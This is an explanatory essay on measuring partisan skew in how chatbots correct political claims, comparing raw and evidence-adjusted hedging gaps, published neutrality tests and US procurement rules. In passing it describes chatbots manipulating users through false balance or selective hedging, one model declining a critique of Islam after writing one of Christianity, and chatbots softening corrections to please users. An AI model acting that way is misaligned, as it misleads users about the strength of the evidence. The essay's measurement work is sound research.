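# Measuring partisan skew in chatbot corrections after accounting for the evidence

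## Raw gaps and evidence-adjusted gaps in how chatbots correct claims

Partisan skew in chatbot corrections is a chatbot's tendency to correct false claims popular on one side of politics more firmly than those popular on the other, when the evidence doesn't justify the difference. The skew is hard to measure because some false claims are thoroughly debunked while experts still argue over others, so a chatbot that follows the evidence will correct some more firmly than others. Metrics of partisan skew therefore compare the firmness of a chatbot's replies with an outside measure of how sure informed people are that each claim is wrong.

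Two claims from American politics differ in how well the evidence supports them. The first, which circulates mainly on the left, is that dominant corporations were a significant cause of the high US inflation of the early 2020s because they used their market power to raise prices. The second, which circulates mainly on the right, is that widespread fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Most economists reject the inflation claim. The Clark Center, a University of Chicago body that polls economists, asked its US panel about a version of it, and 41 experts answered. After the centre weighted each answer by the expert's confidence in it, 52% disagreed, 27% strongly disagreed, 12% were uncertain and about a tenth agreed or strongly agreed. The evidence for the election claim is much weaker. Judges, election officials and auditors tested it against ballots and records, and found nothing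 that could have changed the result. No such direct check exists for the inflation claim, which depends on what prices would have been in more competitive markets.

Suppose a chatbot answers the election claim with "That is false" and the inflation claim with "Most economists doubt this, though some think market power played a part". The claim from the right gets the firmer correction, but this alone does not show bias, since a fact-checker with no political leaning might well have given the same two answers. The chatbot could still be biased, because its reply on inflation may be softer than the economists' doubts justify, and nobody can tell from the difference in tone whether it is. The problem would be the same if the debunked claim came from the left and the contested one from the right.

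### Terms

A correction is a chatbot's reply that tells the user a claim is false or misleading. The hedging score, H, measures how heavily the reply qualifies that verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. A flat "No, that is false" scores 0. A reply that sets out arguments on both sides and gives no clear verdict scores 1 and barely counts as a correction. "There is little support for this, although some economists disagree" scores somewhere in between.

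The reference is the people or institution whose judgement of a claim serves as the standard. It might be a team of professional fact-checkers, a panel of experts, or a group of ordinary people with equal numbers from each party. Reference confidence, E, measures, from 0 to 1, how sure the reference is that the claim is false. A value near 1 means the reference regards the matter as settled, 0.5 means it is undecided, and anything lower means it leans towards believing the claim.

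There is more than one way to convert a real judgement into a value of E. On the inflation claim, 79% of the Clark Center's weighted answers expressed disagreement, which suggests E = 0.79, although a share of experts is not the same as a degree of confidence. Scoring the panel's five possible answers in equal steps, from 0 for "strongly agree" to 1 for "strongly disagree", would give a little under 0.75.

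A left-coded claim mainly circulates on, or benefits, the left, and a right-coded claim mainly circulates on, or benefits, the right. The label describes the claim, not the person asking about it, so a Republican who asks a chatbot about corporate greed and inflation is asking about a left-coded claim. For example, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment on corrections by language models, split six economic misconceptions into two sets by the parties' positions. One set covered rent control, "Buy American" and trade deficits, and the other covered the ideas that tax cuts are revenue-neutral, that government debt works like household debt and that immigration is zero-sum.

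The raw gap is mean hedging on right-coded claims minus mean hedging on left-coded claims, with no adjustments. A negative gap means that the chatbot hedges less when correcting right-coded claims, and so corrects them more firmly, while a positive gap means that it corrects left-coded claims more firmly. The order of subtraction is arbitrary, but every later comparison of hedging uses it.

### Six claims and three chatbots

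The table below uses invented numbers for three left-coded and three right-coded claims. In the reference, all six are more likely false than true, and the right-coded ones have a higher average probability of being false. Chatbot A's hedging exactly matches the remaining doubt in the reference, so H = 1 − E. Chatbot B follows the same rule but hedges 0.05 less on right-coded claims. Chatbot C hedges by 0.25 on every claim.

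| Claim | E | H, chatbot A | H, chatbot B | H, chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Left 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Left 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Right 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Right 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Right 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Mean, left-coded | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Mean, right-coded | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
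| Raw gap | | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

The bottom row alone is misleading because it makes A and B appear to lean against the right, B slightly more than A, and C appear neutral. The example was built so that party plays no part in A's replies. A's whole gap of −0.15 arises because the right-coded claims are more certainly false under the reference. B does treat the two sides differently, but this accounts for only 0.05 of its gap of −0.20. C's gap is zero because it ignores the evidence. It corrects Right 3, which is almost certainly false under the reference, no more firmly than Left 1, which is considerably less certain to be false.

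A line of algebra shows why the raw gap cannot separate these cases. Let d stand for whatever a chatbot adds to its hedging on right-coded claims over and above 1 − E. For A, d is 0, and for B it is −0.05. For any chatbot of this type,

raw gap = d − (mean E of right-coded claims − mean E of left-coded claims).

In the table, the bracket equals 0.15. An observer who has only the chatbot's replies knows the raw gap but neither of the terms that produce it. A raw gap of −0.15 could come from chatbot A on these six claims, or equally from a chatbot with a strong tilt (d = −0.15) on a different set of claims where the evidence is equally strong on both sides. A raw gap of zero does not rule out a tilt either, because a chatbot that hedged 0.15 more than the evidence called for on every right-coded claim would have a raw gap of zero on these six claims.

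The raw gap depends as much on the choice of claims as on the chatbot. A's raw gap is −0.35 when it is tested only on Left 1 and Right 3, but +0.05 when it is tested only on Left 3 and Right 1, which makes it seem to go easier on the right. B does have a tilt, but its raw gap on Left 3 and Right 1 is exactly zero. A tester's choice of claims can therefore unintentionally change the sign of A's result or hide B's tilt.

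The rule H = 1 − E is a convenient simplification. Hedging need not fall one for one as confidence rises, and a reasonable chatbot might drop all its qualifications once E passed 0.9. The raw gap would have the same weakness under any rule that ties hedging to evidence.

### Raw gaps outside the table

Research on content moderation has faced the same problem. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) examines 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a Trump hashtag before the 2020 election and half a Biden hashtag. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4. But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, whether the sites were rated by eight professional fact-checkers or by politically balanced groups of laypeople. The researchers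 concluded that the difference in suspensions is not evidence of bias, though they did not claim to have ruled bias out. One of them, David Rand, said the same point would apply if liberals had been the ones sharing more misinformation.

The parallel with chatbots is close but not exact, because suspensions depend on how much bad material each side shares, while a raw gap in hedging depends on how clearly false each side's claims are. One side could share far more false claims than the other without those claims being any easier to refute.

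Evidence nearer to the second question comes from Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) through which users write corrections to posts. X publishes a note only if users who normally disagree with one another rate it helpful. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 proposed notes and found that 10.41% of those on Republicans' posts passed this test, against 6.78% of those on Democrats' posts. Someone had already disputed each of these posts, so the difference suggests that the disputed Republican posts were, on average, more clearly misleading. This is a rough guide at best, because a note's success probably also depends on how well it is written. Still, if claims drawn from X in that period followed the same pattern, a chatbot like A would show a negative raw gap on them even with no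 tilt.

### Why the question has become practical

Chatbots now correct political claims in public and in great numbers. On X, a user can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under someone else's post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok answers in the thread. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, mostly about politics, economics and current events. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok in all languages from the spring of 2025, and classed 17.8% of the prompts as requests to verify something and 38.0% of the exchanges as political. By March 2026, tens of thousands of users were asking Grok for a fact-check every day, according to *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis,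 2026). *Asking Grok* also found that most of the replies reach few people, so the concern is more about a small tilt repeated over a very large number of answers than about any single one. In *@Grok Is This True?*, both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. That raw difference could come from the posts, the bots or both.

### Where the adjusted metrics come from

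Statisticians studied this problem long before chatbots existed, mostly in work on discrimination. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) begin with the standard example of a bank that approves more loans for white applicants than for minority applicants. The disparity may come from bias or from what they call group composition, meaning that one group contains more applicants who qualify. The raw gap in hedging may likewise come from bias or from differences in the strength of the evidence against each side's claims, which corresponds to applicants' ability to repay.

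The usual remedy is regression, which compares approval rates among applicants with similar incomes, credit histories and other relevant factors. Applied to chatbots, it produces an adjusted gap, the difference in hedging that remains between right-coded and left-coded claims at equal reference confidence. A similar measure, the deviation gap, compares how far the hedging on each group of claims departs from what the reference would warrant.

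The economist Gary Becker proposed a different approach, the outcome test, which uses only the loans that the bank granted. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably held them to a higher standard. The equivalent test for a chatbot uses claims that it corrected with equal confidence. The calibration gap is the difference between the reference's certainty about the right-coded claims and its certainty about the left-coded ones.

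Raw and adjusted gaps can both mislead, and much depends on what the analyst holds constant. Jung and colleagues examined 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police and found that, among people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. That disparity was substantially larger than the one from a conventional regression that controlled for every recorded variable.

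The borrowed methods are harder to check when applied to chatbots. In their original settings, the analyst can compare estimates of risk with what happened, such as whether a loan was repaid or a search found a weapon. Jung and colleagues restrict their method to settings where the decision makers have clearly measurable objectives. Disputed political claims seldom have an outcome to check against, so the analyst has to rely on the reference's judgement instead. If the reference leans to one side, that lean carries over into every adjusted figure.

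This borrowing has produced a family of related methods with no agreed standard form. There is no agreement even on what they should measure. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted across disciplines, and *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic's account of its own test, concedes that there is "no consensus on how to measure" political bias. Studies of chatbots have carried out parts of the comparison in the table, but none is known to have done all of it by regressing graded hedging scores on graded expert confidence for a set of claims coded by party.

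## Equal treatment and equal response to evidence

Much of the disagreement over what to measure is between two ideals of neutrality, equal treatment and equal response to evidence. Let q be any feature of a reply that matters for fairness, such as its length, its willingness to help or its hedging score H. Under equal treatment, a chatbot is neutral if q is the same whenever two prompts differ only in their political side.

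Under equal response to evidence, a chatbot is neutral if its hedging, H, depends only on the strength of the evidence, E, and falls as E rises. This means H = f(E), with the same decreasing function f for left-coded and right-coded claims. If f didn't have to decrease, chatbot C would pass, since it hedges by 0.25 on every claim.

A chatbot can satisfy both ideals with the same pair of replies when two mirrored claims are equally false. When the evidence against one claim is stronger, it can't satisfy both, because equal response to evidence requires less hedging in the reply to that claim, while equal treatment requires the same amount in each.

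### Tests built on mirrored prompts

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, measures equal treatment directly. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair approaches a topic from opposite political sides. Some prompts ask for a persuasive essay or a funny story, while others ask the chatbot to evaluate the evidence for a position or list the research behind it. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assesses the replies on three measures. For even-handedness, it compares the two replies' depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so a pair would score low if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got bullet points. For opposing perspectives, it checks whether a reply acknowledges the other side through caveats or expressions of uncertainty. The third measure is the number of refusals.

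Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety later ran newer models on the same public prompts for *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). The table combines their scores with Anthropic's. A dash marks a figure missing from Anthropic's text.

| Model | Source | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic | 97% | – | – |
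| Grok 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | Anthropic | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Anthropic | 66% | 31% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Phan and colleagues | 91% | 37% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Phan and colleagues | 90% | 42% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Phan and colleagues | 90% | 37% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Phan and colleagues | 82% | 27% | 7% |
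| Grok 4.3 | Phan and colleagues | 53% | 30% | 10% |

The two sets of scores may not be directly comparable. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the grader, and Anthropic found that a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, can noticeably change its score. The set-up may explain part of Grok's drop from 96% to 53%.

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude, by having GPT-5 grade a subsample of the same reply pairs. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Across models, their scores correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for opposing perspectives, the measure closest to hedging. They disagreed most about Llama 4, and Anthropic traced some of the overall disagreement to vague replies. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply merely described the issue as complex,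 while Claude failed it.

None of these scores measures whether a chatbot corrects one side's false claims more firmly than the other's. The opposing-perspectives figure is a single percentage for each model, with no split between left and right, and it includes caveats in essays and stories. Anthropic's stated ideal depends partly on evidence, since it wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". But the even-handedness measure makes no allowance for unequal evidence. If a user asks what research supports each of two opposing positions, and one has far more research behind it, an accurate chatbot will give a thinner answer for the other and may score lower.

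For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five wordings that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model scores each reply separately from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and refusing to engage without good reason. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

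OpenAI's definitions partly account for evidence. Factual disagreement does not count as dismissing the user, and one-sided coverage is a fault only where the other viewpoints are legitimate. A flat correction of the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election could therefore score well. But the grader still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and OpenAI's published method does not separately measure how well the evidence supports each one.

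Phan and colleagues also built their own test from 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. One score measures how symmetrical a model's rhetoric is across a pair, and the other measures how helpful its replies are. They use two scores because a model can achieve symmetry by being cautious about everything. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its symmetry score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

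They then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to improve its symmetry and helpfulness. Their method, consistency training, rewards useful replies that fall midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. Symmetry rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, above every larger model they tested.

The graders work from a list of 38 manipulation techniques. One is false balance, or presenting a consensus view and a fringe view as equally valid. Another is hedging heavily on inconvenient facts while stating convenient ones flatly. A grader cannot recognise false balance without knowing which view is the fringe one, so the test of symmetry also requires a judgement about evidence. This is harder to avoid with subjects such as veganism and the carnivore diet, which are paired in the test. One prompt asks for evidence that each is good, but the evidence may not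 be equally strong. The midpoint between two partisan answers may not match the evidence either.

### What equal treatment has in its favour

A large advantage of equal treatment is that a tester can check it without deciding what is true, by swapping the parties in a prompt and comparing the replies. Any test that conditions on evidence, by contrast, needs an authority to supply E and inherits that authority's lean.

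Outsiders can also check the result. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, and a sceptic from either party can compare two replies side by side without knowing any statistics or relying on an expert panel. In an example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity, but when given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms.

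Of the two ideals, only equal treatment applies to questions of value. No panel can be 90% sure that opposition to the death penalty is false in the way it can be 90% sure that a statistic is false, so E has no clear meaning for these questions.

These advantages are smaller for factual claims. Someone still has to decide which prompts mirror each other, and a tester who doesn't judge whether the claims are true cannot tell whether a chatbot corrects one side more firmly because of bias or because the evidence warrants it.

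### The argument for conditioning on evidence

The argument runs as follows:

1. False claims differ in how well the evidence refutes them.
2. In a given set of claims, the better-refuted ones may come mostly from one party.
3. A good correction is as firm as the evidence against the claim warrants.
4. Therefore, a chatbot can hedge unequally on the two parties' claims without being biased.

A critic might accept that claims differ in this way but doubt that anyone can measure the difference from a politically neutral position. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, suspect that most disputes of fact are really disputes over sources and how to interpret them. If so, E only reflects whose sources the tester trusts. But a rough ordering is often enough. People who trust different economists may rate the claim about corporate power and inflation at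 0.6 or at 0.8, but after the recounts and court cases most of them would rate the election claim higher. The objection is stronger when two claims would get similar ratings, and people who distrust courts, auditors and election officials alike will reject even the rough ordering.

Bias in selecting claims could itself make the evidence uneven. Left-leaning researchers might collect blatant falsehoods from the right and more arguable ones from the left. That would be a serious fault in the sample, but also a reason to adjust for evidence. Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since politically balanced groups of laypeople have also found that the two sides share misinformation at different rates.

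In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) goes much further than the argument requires. He holds that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, and that giving false claims equal weight could make a model look more neutral but would make it less honest. He relies partly on *On the Relationship Between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), in which Suyash Fulay and colleagues found that training for truthfulness increased left-leaning bias. Phan and colleagues cite the same finding as a reason to correct models after training. The finding is compatible with both readings, because the shift to the left could come from the facts or from a slant that the training introduced along with them. Distinguishing the two would require comparing each claim with the evidence.

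Corrections as firm as the evidence warrants may also be less effective in practice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* suggests that a chatbot persuades fewer people if they think it is partisan. If most firm corrections are directed at one side, people on that side may stop listening, and a softer reply might leave more of them with true beliefs. But a chatbot can be courteous, explain its sources and take the user's concern seriously without lowering its stated confidence. Lowering it would misinform the user about how strong the evidence is. That may sometimes be worth doing, but a metric should still record it as a departure from the evidence.

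The maker of a biased chatbot could also use this conclusion as an excuse, attributing any gap to the evidence. But the argument establishes only that a gap can arise without bias. To show that a particular gap did, the developer would have to publish E for each claim and demonstrate that the gap disappears at equal E. A harder problem is that the chatbot and the reference may have learned from the same newspapers and institutions, so their agreement might reflect a shared lean. The argument doesn't solve this problem in general, and the remedy depends on finding a reference that both sides have reason to trust.

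### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues propose a third ideal, which relies on the judgement of people who disagree about the issue. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that a reply receives from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first keep only the replies for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among these, the neutral reply is the one with the smallest difference between s₁ and s₂. Without the first step, a refusal that both sides disliked equally could count as neutral.

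They tested the idea on 20 divisive US issues, using 200 prompts adapted from Reddit posts. Each prompt received eight replies. Five were default answers from different models, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three. Of those three, one was written for each side, and the third was a balanced reply with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants each rated four replies without knowing which model had written them.

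The balanced replies averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. One-sided replies scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and just under 0.5 with the other, so people approved of balanced replies only fairly slightly less than replies favouring their own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. GPT's default replies scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals. The default replies from Claude, Gemini and Llama also leaned liberal, while Grok's scored almost the same with both groups, at 0.60 and 0.61.

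In an earlier study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, rather than their approval of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Models from xAI, the maker of Grok, had the second-strongest perceived slant, a different result from Grok's in the later approval study. The two studies used different models, questions and scales, so the contrast does not show that Grok changed. Instructing models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant and made people more willing to trust the answers.

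Neither result carries over easily to corrections. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to support carbon taxes, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect equal approval to encourage accuracy on factual questions too, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, though they leave this for future research. But people who believe that fraud decided the 2020 election would probably disapprove of an unqualified correction. A chatbot designed to earn equal approval might soften its answer to suit them, and so hedge most on the false beliefs that people hold most firmly.

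Hall acknowledged to Harrison that what users see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that a chatbot that simply states facts might strike them as biased. The neutral answers in his study also used words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides" more often, which would tend to raise H in a correction.

### Hard cases

Many political claims combine a factual error with a value judgement. For example, a user might say that widespread fraud decided the 2020 election and that states should therefore demand photo ID at the polls. A chatbot can correct the fraud claim without hedging and present both sides of the photo ID debate. Equal response to evidence is the right standard for the correction, while equal treatment, or approval from both sides, suits the discussion of photo ID. A scorer who rates the whole reply would count the balanced discussion as hedging and conclude that the correction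 was soft, so H should cover only the factual part.

The two parts are sometimes hard to separate. One of OpenAI's charged conservative prompts begins "Our country is being invaded", which could be a factual claim about the number of people crossing the border or a judgement about what the crossings mean. Either reading is defensible, but a chatbot that corrects the statement as a factual error will get a very different hedging score from one that treats it as a viewpoint.

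The two ideals conflict when mirrored claims are not equally false. For example, the right-coded claim that humans have no effect on the climate contradicts a large body of measurements, while the left-coded claim that climate change will wipe out humanity by 2100 is an unsupported prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that E is 0.95 for the first claim and 0.75 for the second. Under the simple rule H = 1 − E, a chatbot should hedge by 0.05 on the first and 0.25 on the second, and an equal-treatment test would record a tilt of −0.20 against the right. If the developer removed the tilt by setting both scores to 0.15, the chatbot would hedge 0.10 too much on the first claim and 0.10 too little on the second.

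A tester could avoid the conflict by pairing only claims with similar values of E, since both ideals would then require the same replies. But the tester would need a reference to form the pairs, and equal treatment would lose its main advantage of not depending on any judge of the facts.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality in US federal policy

The US government has adopted principles that relate to both ideals. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Truth-seeking means that models prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable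 information is incomplete or contradictory". Ideological neutrality means that models do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and that developers do not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Truth-seeking is close to equal response to evidence, since a model should express doubt where the evidence is uncertain. The neutrality principle, read literally, does not require matching replies. A chatbot can hedge less on a better-refuted claim without manipulating anything, so it can comply with both principles.

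The conflict arises when an agency checks for compliance. Vought tells agencies that they may ask for the results of a vendor's bias tests, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". A truth-seeking model could fail such a test on mirrored claims with unequal evidence. Agencies may also request results from benchmarks that compare a model's performance on ambiguous and straightforward questions, which come closer to testing whether its confidence follows the evidence. The memo has no rule for cases where the two kinds of result disagree. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

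People also disagree about what counts as ideological. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideology that biases AI and makes it less accurate. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* objects that the order's definition of bias steers models towards the government's own position on contested issues such as DEI.

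The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, has since moved away from the wording on ideology. Its draft contract clause of March 2026 named DEI as an example of prohibited dogma, and the June draft dropped the example, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause, which is mandatory from 19 October 2026, omits the list of principles. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. These requirements mostly concern truth-seeking, but the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

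The Pentagon has kept both principles. Under the guidance described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output appears to violate the principles. In *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, Lyskawa (2026) warns that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly. A contractor accused of correcting one party's claims more firmly could reply that the evidence against those claims was stronger, but the OMB memo does not specify who would settle a dispute over the evidence.

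## Scoring a chatbot's hedging and coding claims by party

A contractor defending a chatbot against a charge of partisan correction first has to give each reply a hedging score, H, and code each claim as left or right. Choices at either step can produce a false partisan gap or hide a real one.

### Four ways to score a reply

The simplest method is to count hedge words such as "may", "probably" and "perhaps". *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to look for overconfidence on contested topics. One language model proposes topics on which another, GPT-4o-mini, might present disputed claims as settled, and writes questions such as whether seed oils cause inflammation. A program then checks each answer against a list of hedge words and tests whether more than 33% of the answers contain none. That threshold is an assumption about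 how often a well-calibrated model should hedge and doesn't measure how contested each topic is. The test is part of a suite that also covers settled topics, where a good answer would need few hedges.

An answer without hedge words may sound more certain than the model is. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model wrote no hedge word in 67% of its answers, and 58.7% of those were correct. Of the answers in which it said it was confident, 79.9% were correct. This matters little for H as a description of what the user reads, but it makes a low H weak evidence of what the chatbot "believes".

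A second method assigns each phrase the probability that readers take it to mean, so "possibly" and "almost certainly" no longer count the same. H is then 1 minus that probability.

The third method has a language model grade the whole reply. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) uses a numeric score for decisiveness, because splitting answers into hedged and unhedged groups together phrases of very different strength. The graders in *Jagged Judges* (2026) rate hedging from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and a tester can convert this rating to H by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.

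Finally, a tester can ask the chatbot how sure it is, from 0 to 100, that the claim is false. The answer is easy to process, but ordinary users never see it. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice exam and found that confidence inferred by a grader from the models' wording matched their accuracy better than the numbers they gave. However, the grader tended to score replies that ignored the required format as highly uncertain, so a chatbot that answered one party's claims in a messier format could appear to hedge more on them.

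### Building a hedge lexicon

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a lexicon for the phrase-mapping method. They use it to rewrite answers so that the wording matches a target level of confidence, but a scorer can read it the other way, from phrase to number. They built it in four steps:

1. They asked language models for expressions that people use to convey certainty, from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt".
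2. For each phrase, a model wrote 20 sentences based on templates that nobody can check, such as "The neighbour is home" or "The movie is good". It had instructions to add no other hedges.
3. Three small language models rated how confident each sentence sounded, from 0 to 100, ignoring its content. Each rated every sentence three times, giving up to 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 scores per phrase.
4. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over that range with two parameters, α and β.

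The sentences are bland because a rater who read "The election was probably stolen" might react to the politics as well as to "probably".

The mean of the curve, α/(α + β), is how confident the phrase sounds on average. The sum α + β, called the concentration, is higher when the raters agree more closely. Yeh and colleagues fit the lexicon by maximum likelihood, but a simpler method, which they use for whole replies, needs only the mean m and variance v of the scores:

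α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1, and α = m(α + β).

Suppose two phrases both have a mean of 0.70, but the variance is 0.021 for one and 0.07 for the other, so their concentrations are 9 and 2. Both phrases give H = 0.30, but readers disagree much more about how to interpret the second, so a small gap in hedging that depends on it is less reliable.

The raters for this lexicon are models used in place of human readers. Their scores correlated at about 0.85 with human ratings from a dataset that Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* The models' instructions included examples from that dataset, so the check is not fully independent.

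The human dataset also has limits. Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four chatbots answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, and five people rated each of 10,000 answers. The researchers then discarded ratings far from the average for each level, which left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings and 1,622 answers. Only 64 of those answers came from the high-confidence level, where unhedged corrections would fall. The filter probably also removed some real disagreement between raters.

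Even so, the dataset is much richer than the list of 18 phrases researchers used to check earlier graders. It also lets researchers compare methods directly. GPT-5, given a simple prompt to rate the answers, was typically off by about 13.5 points out of 100, while a small model trained on human ratings was off by about 7. The small model had trained on the same kind of answer, so its advantage might shrink on political corrections.

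A scorer also has to decide which phrases to look up. The extraction prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) excludes some phrases as too specific, including "most biographical accounts indicate". Under a similar rule, "most economists doubt this" might not count as a hedge, even if it is the chatbot's entire verdict on a claim.

### Two replies, four scores

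Suppose a chatbot gives these two replies, the first to the right-coded claim about election fraud and the second to the left-coded claim about corporate power and inflation.

*Election reply:* "I understand why this might worry you, and some people may still disagree. But the claim is false. Recounts and court cases found no fraud that could have changed the result."

*Inflation reply:* "Economists have found little support for this claim, and most of them reject it."

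The scores below are invented but follow plausible rules. The word count adds 0.25 for each hedge word, up to a maximum score of 1.

| Method | H, election reply | H, inflation reply | Gap (right minus left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge-word count | 0.75 | 0.00 | +0.75 |
| Phrase mapping | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Language-model grader | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Chatbot's own number | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.18 |

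Even the direction of the gap depends on the method. The word count includes "might", "may" and "could" in the election reply, though none of them weakens the verdict. It misses the hedging in the inflation reply, which uses none of the listed words. Phrase mapping uses only the words that carry the verdict, which are "is false" in the election reply and "little support" and "most of them reject it" in the inflation reply. The grader counts the remark that some people disagree as hedging. In the last row, a chatbot reports being 98% sure that the election claim is false and 80% sure about the inflation claim.

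### Hedging and what resembles it

A grader that scores hedging could easily mistake a courteous correction for a hedged one. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They took comments that answered yes and had a language model rewrite them to engage more warmly with the poster's view. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet standard measures rated them as substantially more sycophantic. But receptive language, as psychologists define it, includes some hedging, so a reply can keep its verdict and still sound less sure of it. A scorer therefore needs to record both the verdict and its strength.

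Added context is harder to classify, because some caveats show where the evidence is thin and others only protect the writer. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate the two by checking each sentence against the writer's source material. They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers older than ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. Another model labelled every sentence without knowing who had written the text. A limitation found in the source counted as grounded, and a new doubt without support counted as an ungrounded qualification.

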